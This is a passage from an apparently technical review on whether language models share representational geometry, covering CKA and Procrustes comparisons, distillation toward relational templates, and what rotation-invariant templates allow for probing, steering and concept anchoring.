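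Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, find much closer agreement when they compare words instead of sentences. For each word t, they calculate the direction in which an activation has to move to make the model more likely to produce that word:

v_t = Jᵀu_t.

Here u_t is the word's vector at the output layer, and J is the average effect, over many texts, of a small change to an activation on the final layer. When a linear map is applied to the activations, these directions change by the map's inverse transpose, as the token vectors at the output layer do. Their angles are therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if the map is a rotation, with or without a change of scale.

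Murphy and Brostow compared 23 models from five families on 1,456 words. In late layers, the average CKA between models from different families was 0.78, and shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. They used the debiased version of CKA and compared layers at the same relative depth, so this result avoids the two effects of size that Gröger and colleagues describe. The score increased with model size only up to about one billion parameters. Global agreement may therefore stop growing in language models too, though at a high level.

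Some of the agreement comes directly from the output layer, since the vectors u_t alone gave a CKA of 0.64. Averaging over texts also removes differences between individual contexts. The words' average activations had a CKA of 0.76, which rose to 0.88 after Murphy and Brostow clipped extreme values. This is further evidence that a few large coordinates can distort a comparison of activations.

They also tested whether the shared geometry affects what models do. They fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words, then used it to transfer the directions of 300 other words. Adding a transferred direction to the second model's activations made that model more likely to produce the word. The rotation achieved 92 per cent of the effect of an unconstrained linear map. This is strong evidence for a template defined up to rotation, but the comparison is with another fitted map, not with the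 second model's own directions. A linear map also has many more parameters than a rotation, so the rotation can do nearly as well partly because it overfits less.

Rotations also worked between language and vision. Adding a direction from a text-only model to the image patches in a vision-language model changed that model's answer from "dog" to "elephant". Other tests used image classifiers that had never seen text. Average directions for whole concepts therefore seem to transfer more easily between kinds of data than the results for individual images and captions suggest.

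*The Shared Substrate of Modern Encoders* (Radwan, 2026) reports an even higher figure for six language models, a median of 0.907 on a null-calibrated version of CKA. The score compares leading directions of variation, so it is a weak measure of similarity in the others. Radwan estimates that the structure shared by vision models has only about 3.5 dimensions. The paper makes very broad claims and has a single author, so its figure needs independent confirmation.

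*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 language models on 800 problems with ordinary CKA. It uses permutation tests for its main comparisons, but a statistically significant score can still be inflated. With 800 inputs and 4,096 dimensions of equal variance, unrelated models would have a CKA of about 0.84.

None of these language-only studies repeats You and colleagues' test of shared neighbours with increasingly strict distances, so the cross-modal result applies only partly to language models. Language models clearly share more than neighbours, but we don't know how closely their distances match within a neighbourhood.

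### Matching spaces without matched items

Research on translation offers another kind of evidence. Murphy and Brostow trace this research to studies that mapped word vectors between languages, first with general linear maps and then with rotations. Later work found such maps without a dictionary. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), which aligns language models trained on separate languages, notes that a rotation is usually more stable and more accurate than a general linear map. This suggests that the spaces have a similar global shape.

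*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) applies the idea to text embeddings, the vectors that search systems use to compare documents. Its method, vec2vec, works without matched texts or access to the model that produced the vectors. It trains translators to turn one model's vectors into vectors that resemble another's, can be translated back to the originals, and preserve the similarities between texts. The best translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct vectors.

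Unpaired translation can succeed only if the shape of the whole set distinguishes its parts. Twelve months spaced evenly around a ring couldn't be matched, because rotating the ring by any number of months gives the same shape. The success of vec2vec is therefore evidence that embedding models share a detailed global arrangement. But its translators are nonlinear networks, so the result alone doesn't show that the spaces differ by a rotation. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) later obtained similar alignments with a linear map, which supports a simpler relation. Embedding models are also trained specifically to place similar texts close together, so they may agree with each other more than the inner layers of ordinary language models do.

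Sparse autoencoders let researchers compare features instead of inputs. They rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary, and many of these features respond to a recognisable concept. Lan and colleagues (2024) paired features across language models by how strongly their responses to the same text correlated, then compared how the paired features were arranged in each model. The arrangements were more alike than with random pairing, especially in the middle layers. This supports templates for relations between features as well as between inputs. But choosing pairs by correlation favours features that both models have, so the result is weaker evidence about features that only one model has.

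### What each template asks of the models

A fixed-coordinate template requires models to put the same concept on the same axis. None of the evidence for convergence supports this, because every measure above is either unaffected by rotation or fits a rotation before comparing models. The template loses no information, but models do not share the axes it adds.

Templates defined up to rotation, such as Procrustes-aligned targets and tables of distances or inner products, fit language models better. They are still too strict if every distance has to match exactly. A rank correlation of 0.53 leaves many differences between models, and distances to even shared neighbours may differ by 15 to 20 per cent between images and text. A sensible loss would tolerate errors of that size and apply to concept averages, where agreement is greatest. The Gram loss emphasises the largest directions of variation,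 which helps if models share those directions, while a Procrustes loss is more likely to enforce weaker details specific to one model.

Relative representations have similar requirements, but only for similarities to the anchors. When the anchors are far apart, these similarities mainly describe the coarse layout, which is what matches best across language models. A template with many anchors close together would again depend on fine-scale distances.

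Language models seem to share more structure than a template defined up to any linear map can capture. Such a template leaves out the angles between concepts, but the rotations in Murphy and Brostow's experiment preserved those angles and lost only 8 per cent of the effect. Allowing any linear map makes more sense at the output layer of a model without RMSNorm, where training does not determine the angles.

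The order of distances is a compromise between exact distances and neighbours. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, by Soares and colleagues, introduces two indices that compare this order. The triplet index uses comparisons of item i's distances to j and k, while the quadruplet index uses comparisons of the distances within two separate pairs. As You and colleagues explain, the triplet index has a formal link to agreement between neighbours.

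A ring of months has 12 × 55 = 660 triplet comparisons. Sixty are ties, such as whether January is closer to December or February, and the other 600 are enough to fix the calendar order. Unlike a table of distances, these 600 comparisons still hold if the ring is slightly uneven. But an ordinal template for thousands of sentences would include many comparisons where the two distances are almost equal and models disagree, so it should leave those out.

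Neighbour templates are the best-supported description of what grows with capability across vision and language, but requiring exactly the same neighbours is far too strict when fewer than two in ten match. The number of items also matters, because ten neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent of 1,024 items but the nearest 0.001 per cent of a million, where they reflect much finer distinctions. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* cites work by Koepke and colleagues showing that neighbour scores can be fragile when the scale of the evaluation changes. A neighbour template also omits the global layout that language models share, including which groups of concepts lie far apart.

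The labelled edges of a spanning tree keep some of that layout, because the tree has to connect every group. But small changes in distance can change which edges are in the tree. A template could instead require two groups to join before either joins a third, without specifying which pair of points connects them, though it would still ignore distances and loops.

An unlabelled persistence diagram keeps exact distances, which differ between models, and drops the labels, even though agreement on labelled relations is the best-supported finding across kinds of data. You et al. studied only the edges that merge clusters, so their results don't show whether separately trained models share loops such as the ring of months.

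## What does it cost to train a model towards such a template?

Training towards a template usually means minimising L_task + λ · L_template, where λ sets how much weight the template term gets. The drawback is the rise in task loss compared with training without the template. This rise should be small if the template matches what models learn anyway or leaves many arrangements open.

### Why a looser target should cost less

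Suppose we accept only networks whose template loss is below some tolerance. Every network that meets this tolerance for a ring of months in fixed coordinates also meets it for a ring defined up to rotation, because the fixed ring belongs to the equivalence class. The lowest task loss among accepted networks therefore can't be higher with the looser template. The optimiser can settle on any orientation, so the template conflicts with the task only through properties that rotation preserves, such as the angle between January and April. This argument compares the best possible networks at equal tolerance, so it doesn't guarantee the same result for two training runs with the same λ.

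Allowing the template to rotate may also bring no benefit. If the surrounding weights can compensate for any rotation, every network with a ring in some orientation can be converted into one with the same outputs and the ring in the prescribed orientation, so the lowest possible task loss is the same for the fixed and rotatable templates. A fixed template leads to a higher task loss only if the weights can't compensate for the rotation or if training has trouble finding the equivalent network.

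Training towards a fixed template is likely to cause trouble when the model already has the ring in another orientation. The template moves the months around the ring but sends no gradient to the later layers that use them, so those layers adapt only once the task loss starts to rise. Markou and colleagues had a similar difficulty with image classifiers. Some runs failed to reach a fixed frame that worked well in others.

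Fixed templates at several layers can also conflict. If the residual stream carries the representations of the months unchanged from one layer to the next, the network can't satisfy two templates that put January on different axes. Templates defined up to rotation don't create this conflict.

### When the freedom to rotate doesn't help

If a template's invariants don't suit the task, no member of its equivalence class will. Suppose a network needs to pick out the seven months with 31 days using a single linear readout. A template with the ring's exact Gram matrix confines the months to a plane, where a linear readout can only separate one unbroken run of months from the rest. The 31-day months don't form such a run, so a linear readout can't pick them out in any orientation of the ring. A nonlinear layer could, but it would need extra neurons.

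The network can get around the template by moving these seven months a distance c out of the plane. This adds c² to 49 entries of the Gram matrix, so the squared Gram loss is 49c⁴, or about 0.005 when c is 0.1. The Procrustes loss for the same move can be as high as 7c², or 0.07. A readout with large weights can then amplify the small out-of-plane component. So a low template loss, especially a low Gram loss, may mean that the network has moved the information the task needs into a small component outside the template.

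The weight λ sets the trade-off between the task and the template. As a simple model, suppose the task works best when two concepts have a cosine of a, the template specifies t, and training minimises (x − a)² + λ(x − t)². The solution is x = (a + λt)/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, the cosine moves one eleventh of the way towards the template, which reduces the template loss by 17 per cent and adds less than 1 per cent of the squared gap (a − t)² to the task loss. With λ = 10, the template loss falls by 99 per cent, but the task loss rises by 83 per cent of the squared gap. The task loss rises slowly at first and faster as the cosine approaches t. If a and t are equal, the template doesn't increase the task loss at any weight.

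### Restoring a damaged language model

Han tests several losses by damaging a language model and training it to match the original, which serves as the teacher. He defines the teacher's equivalence class as all matrices cHQ, where H holds the activations for a fixed set of inputs, Q is orthogonal and c is a positive number. From this definition he derives three kinds of supervision:

- compare relations between inputs, through CKA or Gram matrices scaled to equal size;
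- align the student's activations with the teacher's, then match coordinates;
- match only the output probabilities.

A relational loss on activations alone can't distinguish the orientation the next layer requires from other orientations. Han recommends output matching as the main loss, with a relational loss added for structure.

The harshest test replaced the weights in all 24 decoder layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B with random ones and kept only the embeddings. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and the ideal ratio of the student's perplexity to the teacher's is about 1.

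| Loss | CKA with teacher | Perplexity relative to teacher | Same top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA only | 0.999 | about 3,000,000 | about 0% |
| Outputs only | 0.894 | 1.02 | 99% |
| Both | 0.992 | 1.07 | 92% |

The last two rows show that adding the CKA loss brought the geometry much closer to the teacher's, but raised perplexity by about 5 per cent and lowered agreement by 7 points. The teacher has the same architecture and satisfies both losses perfectly, so the invariants can't conflict with the task. The worse performance must come from the difficulty of optimising both losses in a limited training run.

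Han blames the collapse in the first row on orientation, since the output layer depends on coordinates that the CKA loss doesn't constrain. Another possible cause is that the CKA loss uses only the last token of each text, while the output loss uses every token. When Han restricted the output loss to the last token as well, perplexity stayed more than 700 times the teacher's. The student's activations can also have errors in directions with little variance despite a CKA of 0.999. Fitting one rotation between the student's and the teacher's final activations, then running the output layer, would show how much of the damage is due to orientation.

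Han trained damaged models with a fixed-coordinate loss but judged the results only by CKA. With mild damage, this loss performed about as well as the CKA loss. With the most severe damage, it reached a CKA of 0.967 on text similar to the training data and 0.850 on other text, compared with 0.994 and 0.897 for the CKA loss. The comparison favours the CKA loss, which trains directly on the measure used for scoring, and it doesn't show how much either loss reduces task performance.

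The choice of training inputs mattered more. With 40 per cent of the middle layers replaced, training with the CKA loss restored CKA to 0.998 on text like the training data, but only to 0.53 on other text. Adding that other text to the training data raised the 0.53 to 0.996. A template therefore needs training inputs from every domain where people intend to use it.

Output matching also restored larger models. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity was 2.3 times the teacher's when the output layer stayed frozen and 1.2 times when it was trained. Han argues that this layer has to learn which orientation to read, because it doesn't share weights with the input embeddings as it does in the smaller model. But the frozen layer was the teacher's and already fixed an orientation, so the gain may simply come from training more weights.

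A separate experiment suggests that small mismatches are more harmful near the output. Han perturbed blocks of layers, transplanted them into fresh copies of the model, and counted a transplant as a success if perplexity less than doubled. Of 135 transplants, 64 per cent succeeded, but blocks close to the output failed even when their CKA with the original was about 1.00.

### A student with a different width

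In those experiments the student was a damaged copy of the teacher. Han also trained an undamaged Qwen2.5-0.5B, with 896 coordinates per activation, to imitate Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 1,536. A learned linear map took the student's activations into the teacher's space. After 2,000 steps, the student's perplexity, averaged over three runs, had fallen from 21.15 to 20.77 with output matching alone and to 20.94 when the activation loss was added. Perplexity was 0.16 higher with the activation loss, a small difference that appeared in every run.

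Without output matching, perplexity rose above one million. Han treats this activation loss as coordinate matching that depends on the student's orientation, but the learned map can absorb a rotation of the student's activations and leave the loss unchanged. The jump in perplexity is better evidence that a loose target is dangerous on its own, because nothing keeps the activations in a form that the output layer can use.

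The small cost might come from a poorly trained map. Han checked this with tiny transformers on an artificial language, solving for the best map at every step. The student agreed with the teacher's top prediction 20.8 per cent of the time without the activation loss and 22.7 per cent with it, a difference within the spread between runs. The paper's text instead gives a change of −0.1 points, also within the spread. In a restoration test with students of a different width, adding the map roughly doubled the training time, and a larger weight made some runs diverge.

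Next-token scores can miss some of the loss in quality. In the same restoration test, students chose the teacher's top token about 98 per cent of the time, but the longer texts they generated drifted away from the teacher's and tended to become repetitive. This happened with and without the map. Han describes the cross-width results as preliminary because they cover one pair of real models and short training runs. He did not test transfer between model families with different vocabularies.

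### Four geometric losses against one teacher

Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025) compare Gram, Procrustes, CKA and learned-projection losses in *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment*. They prove that the Procrustes loss is zero exactly when the Gram loss is zero. A learned-projection loss of zero generally ensures equal Gram matrices only if the projection preserves lengths and angles.

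Their argument against CKA is weaker. They shrink every vector slightly and give all of them the same new coordinate, which changes the Gram matrix while CKA stays close to 1. But this only shifts and rescales the points, and CKA is meant to ignore both changes.

A synthetic test used 22,026 teacher vectors in 1,000 dimensions, chosen so that almost all pairs had an inner product between -0.2 and 0.2. The researchers optimised the student's 500-dimensional vectors directly under each loss, then estimated the size of the largest group in which no two vectors had an inner product above 0.2. They published these counts only as curves. The Procrustes and Gram losses kept the largest groups, though the Gram count fluctuated more. Under the CKA loss, the group shrank even as CKA approached 1. The learned projection gave low and noisy counts.

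CKA was bound to work poorly here because training used batches of 256 vectors, and at these widths even unrelated random vectors would have a CKA of about 0.73. The count is also a poor test of copying, because random vectors in 500 dimensions are nearly orthogonal whether or not they resemble the teacher's. The batches covered at most 8 per cent of all pairs in seven passes.

The tests on language models used a 24-layer BERT as the teacher and a six-layer BERT as the student. The geometric losses compared one middle layer from each. The scores below are for judging grammar (CoLA), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) and recognising paraphrases (MRPC).

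| Training signal | CoLA | RTE | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 51.0 | 61.7 | 81.6 |
| Labels and teacher outputs | 51.5 | 63.9 | 81.3 |
| Labels, outputs and CKA | 52.0 | 64.6 | 81.3 |
| Labels, outputs and Procrustes | 55.0 | 65.7 | 83.5 |
| Outputs and CKA | 52.0 | 64.6 | 81.1 |
| Outputs and Procrustes | 51.0 | 63.4 | 79.1 |
| CKA only | 10.7 | 47.3 | 68.3 |
| Procrustes only | 11.9 | 56.3 | 68.3 |

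Training towards the template, by adding the Procrustes loss to training on labels and outputs, raised scores by 1.8 to 3.5 points. Without labels, Procrustes did worse than CKA on all three tasks. The significance tests compare each method with training on labels, so they don't establish that Procrustes is better than CKA. Training on geometry alone again gave poor results, which Bhattarai and colleagues call "disastrous".

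They also trained OPT-1.3B, a language model, to follow instructions, using a 13-billion-parameter teacher. On three tests of how much its answers overlapped with reference answers, training with the Procrustes loss gave scores of 11.11, 17.59 and 8.33, and training with CKA gave 11.00, 17.57 and 8.30, so the choice of geometric loss made almost no difference. Two existing methods based on the teacher's outputs scored at most 10.83, 15.50 and 7.34, but those models came from another paper. The comparison includes no student trained on the same data without a teacher, so it can't show how much the template itself raises or lowers the scores.

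None of these experiments includes a fixed-coordinate loss. The teacher and student have different widths, so matching coordinates would need a projection. The BERT scores for a learned projection come from earlier work with its own training conditions.

### Relations between tokens

An older method shows that a relational template can be useful even when it is the only training signal, provided that later training teaches the output layers to read the result. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *MiniLMv2*, compress large transformers by matching the relations between the tokens of each text. For the queries, keys and values of one attention layer, they compute

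R = softmax(AAᵀ/√d),

where each row of A holds the vector for one token and d is its width. They train the student to reproduce the teacher's tables R, as measured by KL divergence. As with Gram matrices, the models can differ in width. To allow different numbers of attention heads too, the method joins the vectors from all heads and cuts them into an equal number of pieces in both models.

The students all have six layers. They started from random weights and trained on Wikipedia and books for 400,000 steps before fine-tuning on each task. The table shows the average score over eight language tests and the score for judging grammar.

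| Model | Teacher | Average | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 12 layers | None | 81.5 | 58.9 |
| BERT-small, same size as the full-width students | None | 79.1 | 53.5 |
| TinyBERT | BERT-base | 79.1 | 42.8 |
| *MiniLMv2*, full width | BERT-base | 81.0 | 52.5 |
| *MiniLMv2*, full width | BERT-large | 81.7 | 53.9 |
| *MiniLMv2*, half width | BERT-base | 78.2 | 41.8 |

The full-width student of BERT-base scored 1.9 points higher on average than BERT-small, which trained without a teacher, but 1 point lower on grammar. Wang and colleagues suggest that grammar depends on details better learned by predicting missing words. In preliminary experiments, adding that objective improved the grammar score but slightly lowered the others. TinyBERT, which matches activations and attention patterns layer by layer, offers only a rough comparison with coordinate matching, because the two methods also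 use different layers.

Making the template stricter slightly improved one BERT student's results. Splitting its 768 coordinates into six pieces and allowing rotations only within each piece leaves 48,768 free angles, while splitting them into 48 pieces leaves 5,760. Going from six to 48 pieces raised the student's score from 71.9 to 73.0 on question answering and from 81.9 to 82.4 on inference.

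Another test compared relations among queries and among keys with ordinary attention scores, which compare queries with keys. Training constrains queries and keys separately less than it constrains their attention scores, so the separate relations include some of the teacher's arbitrary choices. They still gave a slightly higher average, 82.2 compared with 81.9. A student with random weights has no established coordinates, so adopting the teacher's choices may do little harm. The extra detail can then help because it comes from a working model.

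Bhattarai and colleagues report that Procrustes matching across all layers scores 56.0 on grammar, against 48.6 for *MiniLMv2*, and 68.2 on RTE, against 69.2. The two *MiniLMv2* figures match that model's results on the benchmark's test sets. On the development sets, the same student scored 53.9 on grammar and 73.0 on RTE. If the Procrustes scores come from the development sets, Procrustes matching leads by 2.1 points on grammar instead of 7.4, and trails by 4.8 points on RTE instead of 1.0.

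### What later methods match

Later work extended relational matching and kept using learned projections. *Feature Structure Distillation with Centered Kernel Alignment in BERT Transferring* (2022) applies CKA within each text, across the texts in a batch and to a stored summary of the wider dataset. *MTA* (2026) combines structural constraints with a learned linear map and a cosine loss that weights important tokens more heavily. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) handles models with different tokenizers. Its projected activation loss is optional, and was particularly useful in some cases where both models had the same architecture. In *Dual-Space Knowledge Distillation with Key-Query Matching for Large Language Models* (2026), projecting each model's activations into the other's space gave much better GPT-2 students than earlier methods.

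A learned projection gives the student more freedom than a rotation does, so a good result is weak evidence that the student has the teacher's angles. Output matching doesn't reliably produce them either. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation made image classifiers more similar to their teachers under CKA, but language students were often less similar than students trained without a teacher. *OWLET* (2026), which trains language models that process video, reports that output matching brought predictions closer while the internal geometry stayed different, so it adds a separate loss on the activations at the end of each response. Researchers who want a particular geometry have to train for it, even when the student already imitates the outputs well.

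### Templates designed by people

Distillation is a favourable test because the template comes from a working model. The teacher's performance shows that its geometry is compatible with doing the task well, at least in a network of its size. There is no such evidence for a ring or table of distances drawn by a person, and its invariants may exclude distinctions that the task needs. Hand-designed templates therefore can't be assumed to produce the 2-point gains seen with Procrustes distillation.

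Markou and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because they tested fixed and rotating versions of the same designed frame under similar conditions. With long training, the rotating frame often finished slightly below an ordinary learned classifier. Even this template had an advantage, because classifiers tend to reach its shape without it. Before training a language model towards a ring of weekdays, researchers could similarly check that existing models already have an approximate ring in calendar order.

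*MiniLMv2* comes closest to a test at pre-training scale. Its main runs started from random weights and processed up to 52 billion tokens, counting repeats. But the students had only 22 to 125 million parameters, and their templates came from trained teachers. The experiments on models with billions of parameters began with trained weights, so they can't show how much a hand-designed template would hurt performance over the full training of a large language model, where even a small conflict with the task would affect every step.

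## How much interpretability survives without fixed coordinates?

A reader can take angles, distances and loops directly from a template that fixes them. But a statement such as "axis 3 means deception" requires fixed coordinates, because rotating the activations can move deception off axis 3 without changing any angle or distance. How much this matters depends on the reader's goal.

### What each task needs

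The table covers five common tasks. "Align" means using labelled examples to find the map between the template and the network.

| Task | Fixed coordinates | Up to rotation | Up to any linear map | Neighbours only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a direction | Look it up | Align | Align | Impossible |
| Detect a concept | Read its coordinate | Align, then measure along its direction | Align, then use a separate probe | Check the nearest labelled examples |
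| Remove a concept | Set its coordinate to zero | Align, then subtract its component | Align, then use both its direction and its probe | Impossible |
| Steer towards a concept | Raise its coordinate | Align, then add its direction | Align, then add its direction | Impossible |
| Compare two models | Only if their axes match | Angles and distances | Linear relations | Shared neighbours |

A purely topological template supports only the last task, through clusters and loops.

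A probe is a vector whose inner product with an activation gives a score for a concept. Suppose January's direction is (1, 0) and April's is (0, 1). Adding (1, 0) to an activation steers it towards January, and the same vector works as a probe because it scores January 1 and April 0. Suppose a linear map then leaves January in place and moves April to (0.5, 1). Adding (1, 0) still steers towards January, but as a probe it now scores April 0.5. The probe that restores the original scores is (1, −0.5). In general, if activations are multiplied by an invertible matrix A, steering directions are also multiplied by A, while probes are multiplied by the inverse transpose of A. For a rotation these two matrices are equal, so the same vector can still be used for both steering and probing.

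Removing a concept depends on the same distinction. The usual method replaces an activation h with h − (h·v)v, where v is the concept's direction. In the new arrangement, this would change April from (0.5, 1) to (0, 1). To leave April unchanged, we have to subtract (h·w)v instead, where w is the probe (1, −0.5).

Angles also predict the side effects of steering. Murphy and Brostow push activations along the direction v_s that makes a word s more likely. To a first approximation, the score of any other word t then changes in proportion to v_t·v_s/‖v_s‖, so one row of the Gram matrix predicts all the side effects without any word's coordinates. If the months' directions form an evenly spaced ring, a push towards January raises February's score by 87 per cent as much as January's, leaves April's unchanged and lowers July's by as much as it raises January's.

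### Restoring the names

Suppose we know where r linearly independent anchors lie in both the template and the network, and the rotations Q and Q′ both map the template anchors to the network anchors. Then aQ = aQ′ for every template anchor a, so Q′Qᵀ fixes every vector in the anchors' span and can only rotate or reflect the d − r dimensions orthogonal to it. The anchors therefore let us match every template direction in their span to a network direction, but none outside it.

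A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has 8,386,560 free angles. Fixing the positions of January and April determines 8,189 of them, exactly the number of arbitrary choices in a fixed-coordinate ring. Changing the other 8,378,371 angles doesn't move any month.

Anchors are less useful if the network can differ from the template by any linear map, because they still fix the steering directions in their span but not the probes. In the example above, January stayed at (1, 0), and its probe changed only because April moved. Detecting January would require anchors for every concept that might interfere with it.

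Even when we know the shape exactly, we need labels to tell which point is which. A regular seven-sided ring has 14 symmetries (seven rotations and seven reflections), so the days of the week can be assigned to its corners in calendar order in 14 equally good ways. Labelling Monday leaves two, because the week can still run clockwise or anticlockwise. Labelling a second day determines the direction. For a ring of months, the two labelled months must not be opposite each other, as January and July are, because the direction would still be unknown.

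### Weekday rings in language models

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found rings of this kind in trained language models. The days of the week clustered at the corners of a heptagon, and the months at the corners of a twelve-sided figure. They also asked whether positions between the corners mean anything. In Mistral 7B, the phrase "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, which suggested the ring might represent time continuously.

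Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in three models and concluded that the ring is better described as seven separate states. They averaged the activations for each day of the week over many sentences, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages, and moved activations along it in equal steps. When they did this at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's later activations and predictions changed little near each day's average and quickly between averages. Moving activations near the output gave smoother changes, which may explain why Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found a continuous effect.

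Time of day shifted activations around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours. Prompts that expressed doubt between two days moved activations towards the centre of the ring instead of around it.

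A template for weekdays can therefore specify the seven corners and their order, but a reader shouldn't interpret the points between them. Persistent homology can't distinguish seven separate states in a ring from seven samples of a continuous circle. The evidence for separate states is incomplete, because the output scores for the day names cause part of the step-like pattern, and Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify a state. Weekdays are also naturally separate, so a continuous property such as colour might behave differently.

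Their results on ordinary web text are more useful for alignment. For each excerpt ending in a weekday, they replaced the day with each of the other six and compared the seven activations. The preceding text shifted the whole ring and sometimes changed its size, but hardly rotated it. A rotation fitted on one set of sentences should therefore work on others if we correct for the shift.

The correction matters because activations for the same day had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the ring's radius, and neighbouring days are only 0.90 radii apart. If the scatter were normal and equal in all directions, choosing the nearest corner by angle would give the right day about two thirds of the time. Subtracting the average of the seven versions reduced the scatter to 0.23 radii, which would raise the accuracy to about 99 per cent. But this subtraction is possible only when the day appears in the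 text and a researcher can replace it, so it wouldn't help to detect a day that the model has inferred.

Finding a recognisable shape in a model's activations also doesn't prove that the model computes with it. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Feucht and colleagues in which a language model represented a cyclic concept as a circle but didn't use it for the calculation.

### Choosing the axis before training

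Sparse Concept Anchoring, the method that Fraser and Wielopolski use to put "red" on a chosen axis, avoids alignment by settling a concept's position in advance. The autoencoder scales every activation z to length 1 and trains on its ordinary reconstruction loss plus some of these terms:

| Term | Formula | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 − z·v, where v is the chosen direction | Labelled examples |
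| Subspace | Sum of z_i² over all axes outside a chosen set | Labelled examples |
| Separation | Average of (z·z′)¹⁰⁰ over pairs of examples | All examples |
| Repulsion from a direction | max(0, z·v) | All examples |
| Repulsion from a set of axes | Sum of z_i² over the axes in the set | All examples |

Because of its high power, the separation term affects only near-duplicates. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, but one with a cosine of 0.9 contributes less than 0.0001.

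About 83 of the 96,064 training examples, or 0.09 per cent, had the label "red". The labels were deliberately unreliable, and even pure red received one only 8 per cent of the time. The task was easier than the small percentage suggests, because the training set contained only 512 different colours, each shown about 188 times. Under the paper's labelling formula, the labels would fall on roughly 30 of these colours, or 6 per cent. Language is far more varied, so the same share of labels might cover much less of a concept.

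The researchers then removed red in two ways. Suppression reversibly subtracts the red component from activations while the network runs. Weight ablation permanently zeroes the weights that write to and read from the red axis. The table gives the rise in squared reconstruction error. Before removal, the error was 0.00 for all these colours.

| Colour | Anchor, suppression | Anchor, ablation | Anchor and repulsion, suppression | Anchor and repulsion, ablation |
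|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey and white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For comparison, the error on red would be 0.25 if the network always produced middle grey and 0.33 on average if it produced random colours. Ablation without repulsion also destroyed cyan, because an anchor doesn't stop other concepts from lying on the same axis. Suppression didn't affect cyan, since it acted only on activations with a positive red component. In the version with repulsion, the extra terms kept all colours off the axis early in training, and the anchor then drew red towards it. So even with fixed coordinates, removing a concept cleanly requires both knowing where it lies and keeping everything else off its axis.

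These results come from the most selective of the good models among 60 training runs. All 60 runs placed the colours as intended, but ablation varied much more in selectivity than suppression did. Fraser and Wielopolski could not find fixed weights that worked well for the extra terms, so they adjusted the weights by hand during training. They warn that ablation may leave traces, because an input whose main component is missing could have an unusually short activation before the network rescales it.

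A 2026 extension anchors red in a small transformer that learns equations such as "red + blue = purple". The model has 64-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of 216 colours. About 0.12 per cent of the training equations are labelled "red", and the label applies to the whole equation rather than a particular word. With the anchor term alone, the other colours and the plus and equals signs also moved towards the red axis. Adding repulsion, and concentrating the anchor term on the positions already closest to the axis, mostly corrected this. Accuracy stayed within 0.02 of models without an anchor. The experiment shows that a transformer can place a concept on a chosen axis, but it didn't test removal or steering.

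### Concept flags in a larger model

In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) apply fixed coordinates to Phi-3-Mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. They reserve 16 of the 3,072 dimensions in the residual stream as flags for five topics: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. A flag should be positive when the model's response requires the topic, even if the text never names it, and zero otherwise.

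Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers write the correct flag values into every layer so the model can learn to use them. In the second, they stop writing them in and add a loss on the squared difference between the flags and their correct values. They train the whole model on about 100 million tokens of synthetic text. Each flag occupies the same dimensions in every layer, so templates at different layers don't conflict by assigning the same concept to different axes.

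Overwriting the flags changed what the model wrote. With "animals" on and "dogs" off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel when asked for a funny story. The paper supports this with sample texts but doesn't report how often the flags work.

To check whether the model still represented the topics outside the flags, Ye and Cui trained linear probes on the remaining 3,056 dimensions. Their average accuracy was 71.9 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent for probes on all dimensions of the original model. For finance, which had no flag, accuracy fell only from 87.0 to 85.4 per cent. For programming, probes outside the flags still reached 93.2 per cent. Some of the information about the topics probably moved into the flags, but much of it remained in the other dimensions. Turning off a flag can therefore steer the model away from a topic without removing the topic from its activations.

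The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 11.04 to 11.16 (about 1 per cent) with 16 flag dimensions, to 12.04 with 64 and to 12.22 (about 11 per cent above the original) with 128. The steady rise suggests that the flags themselves worsen the model's predictions, beyond any effect of training on synthetic text. Five everyday topics are also an easy test, because people can label them consistently. Deception is harder to label, and a flag trained on poor labels would have a misleading name.

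### Reading a model through named anchors

Named anchors can also describe a model that nobody trained towards a template. Chen (2026), in *Lingtai*, takes names of concepts from programming or mathematics, runs each name through the model and records the activation at its last token as an anchor c. For every token that the model then processes, the method computes the similarity of its activation h to each anchor:

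exp(−(2 − 2 cos(h, c))).

Like other relative representations, these similarities don't change when we rotate the whole space. The method used 161 anchors for code and 1,552 for mathematics. The code version slowed generation by 0.7 to 1.6 per cent.

The main result is that the variance of the similarities across anchors tended to be higher when the model was less certain about the next token, with a rank correlation of 0.30 on one set of programming problems. Replacing the named anchors with random vectors reduced the correlation to 0.01, but this doesn't show that the names matter, because random vectors are nearly perpendicular to every activation. Anchors made from the names of unrelated concepts would be a better control. The variance of the raw activations, which involves no names, had a higher correlation of 0.38.

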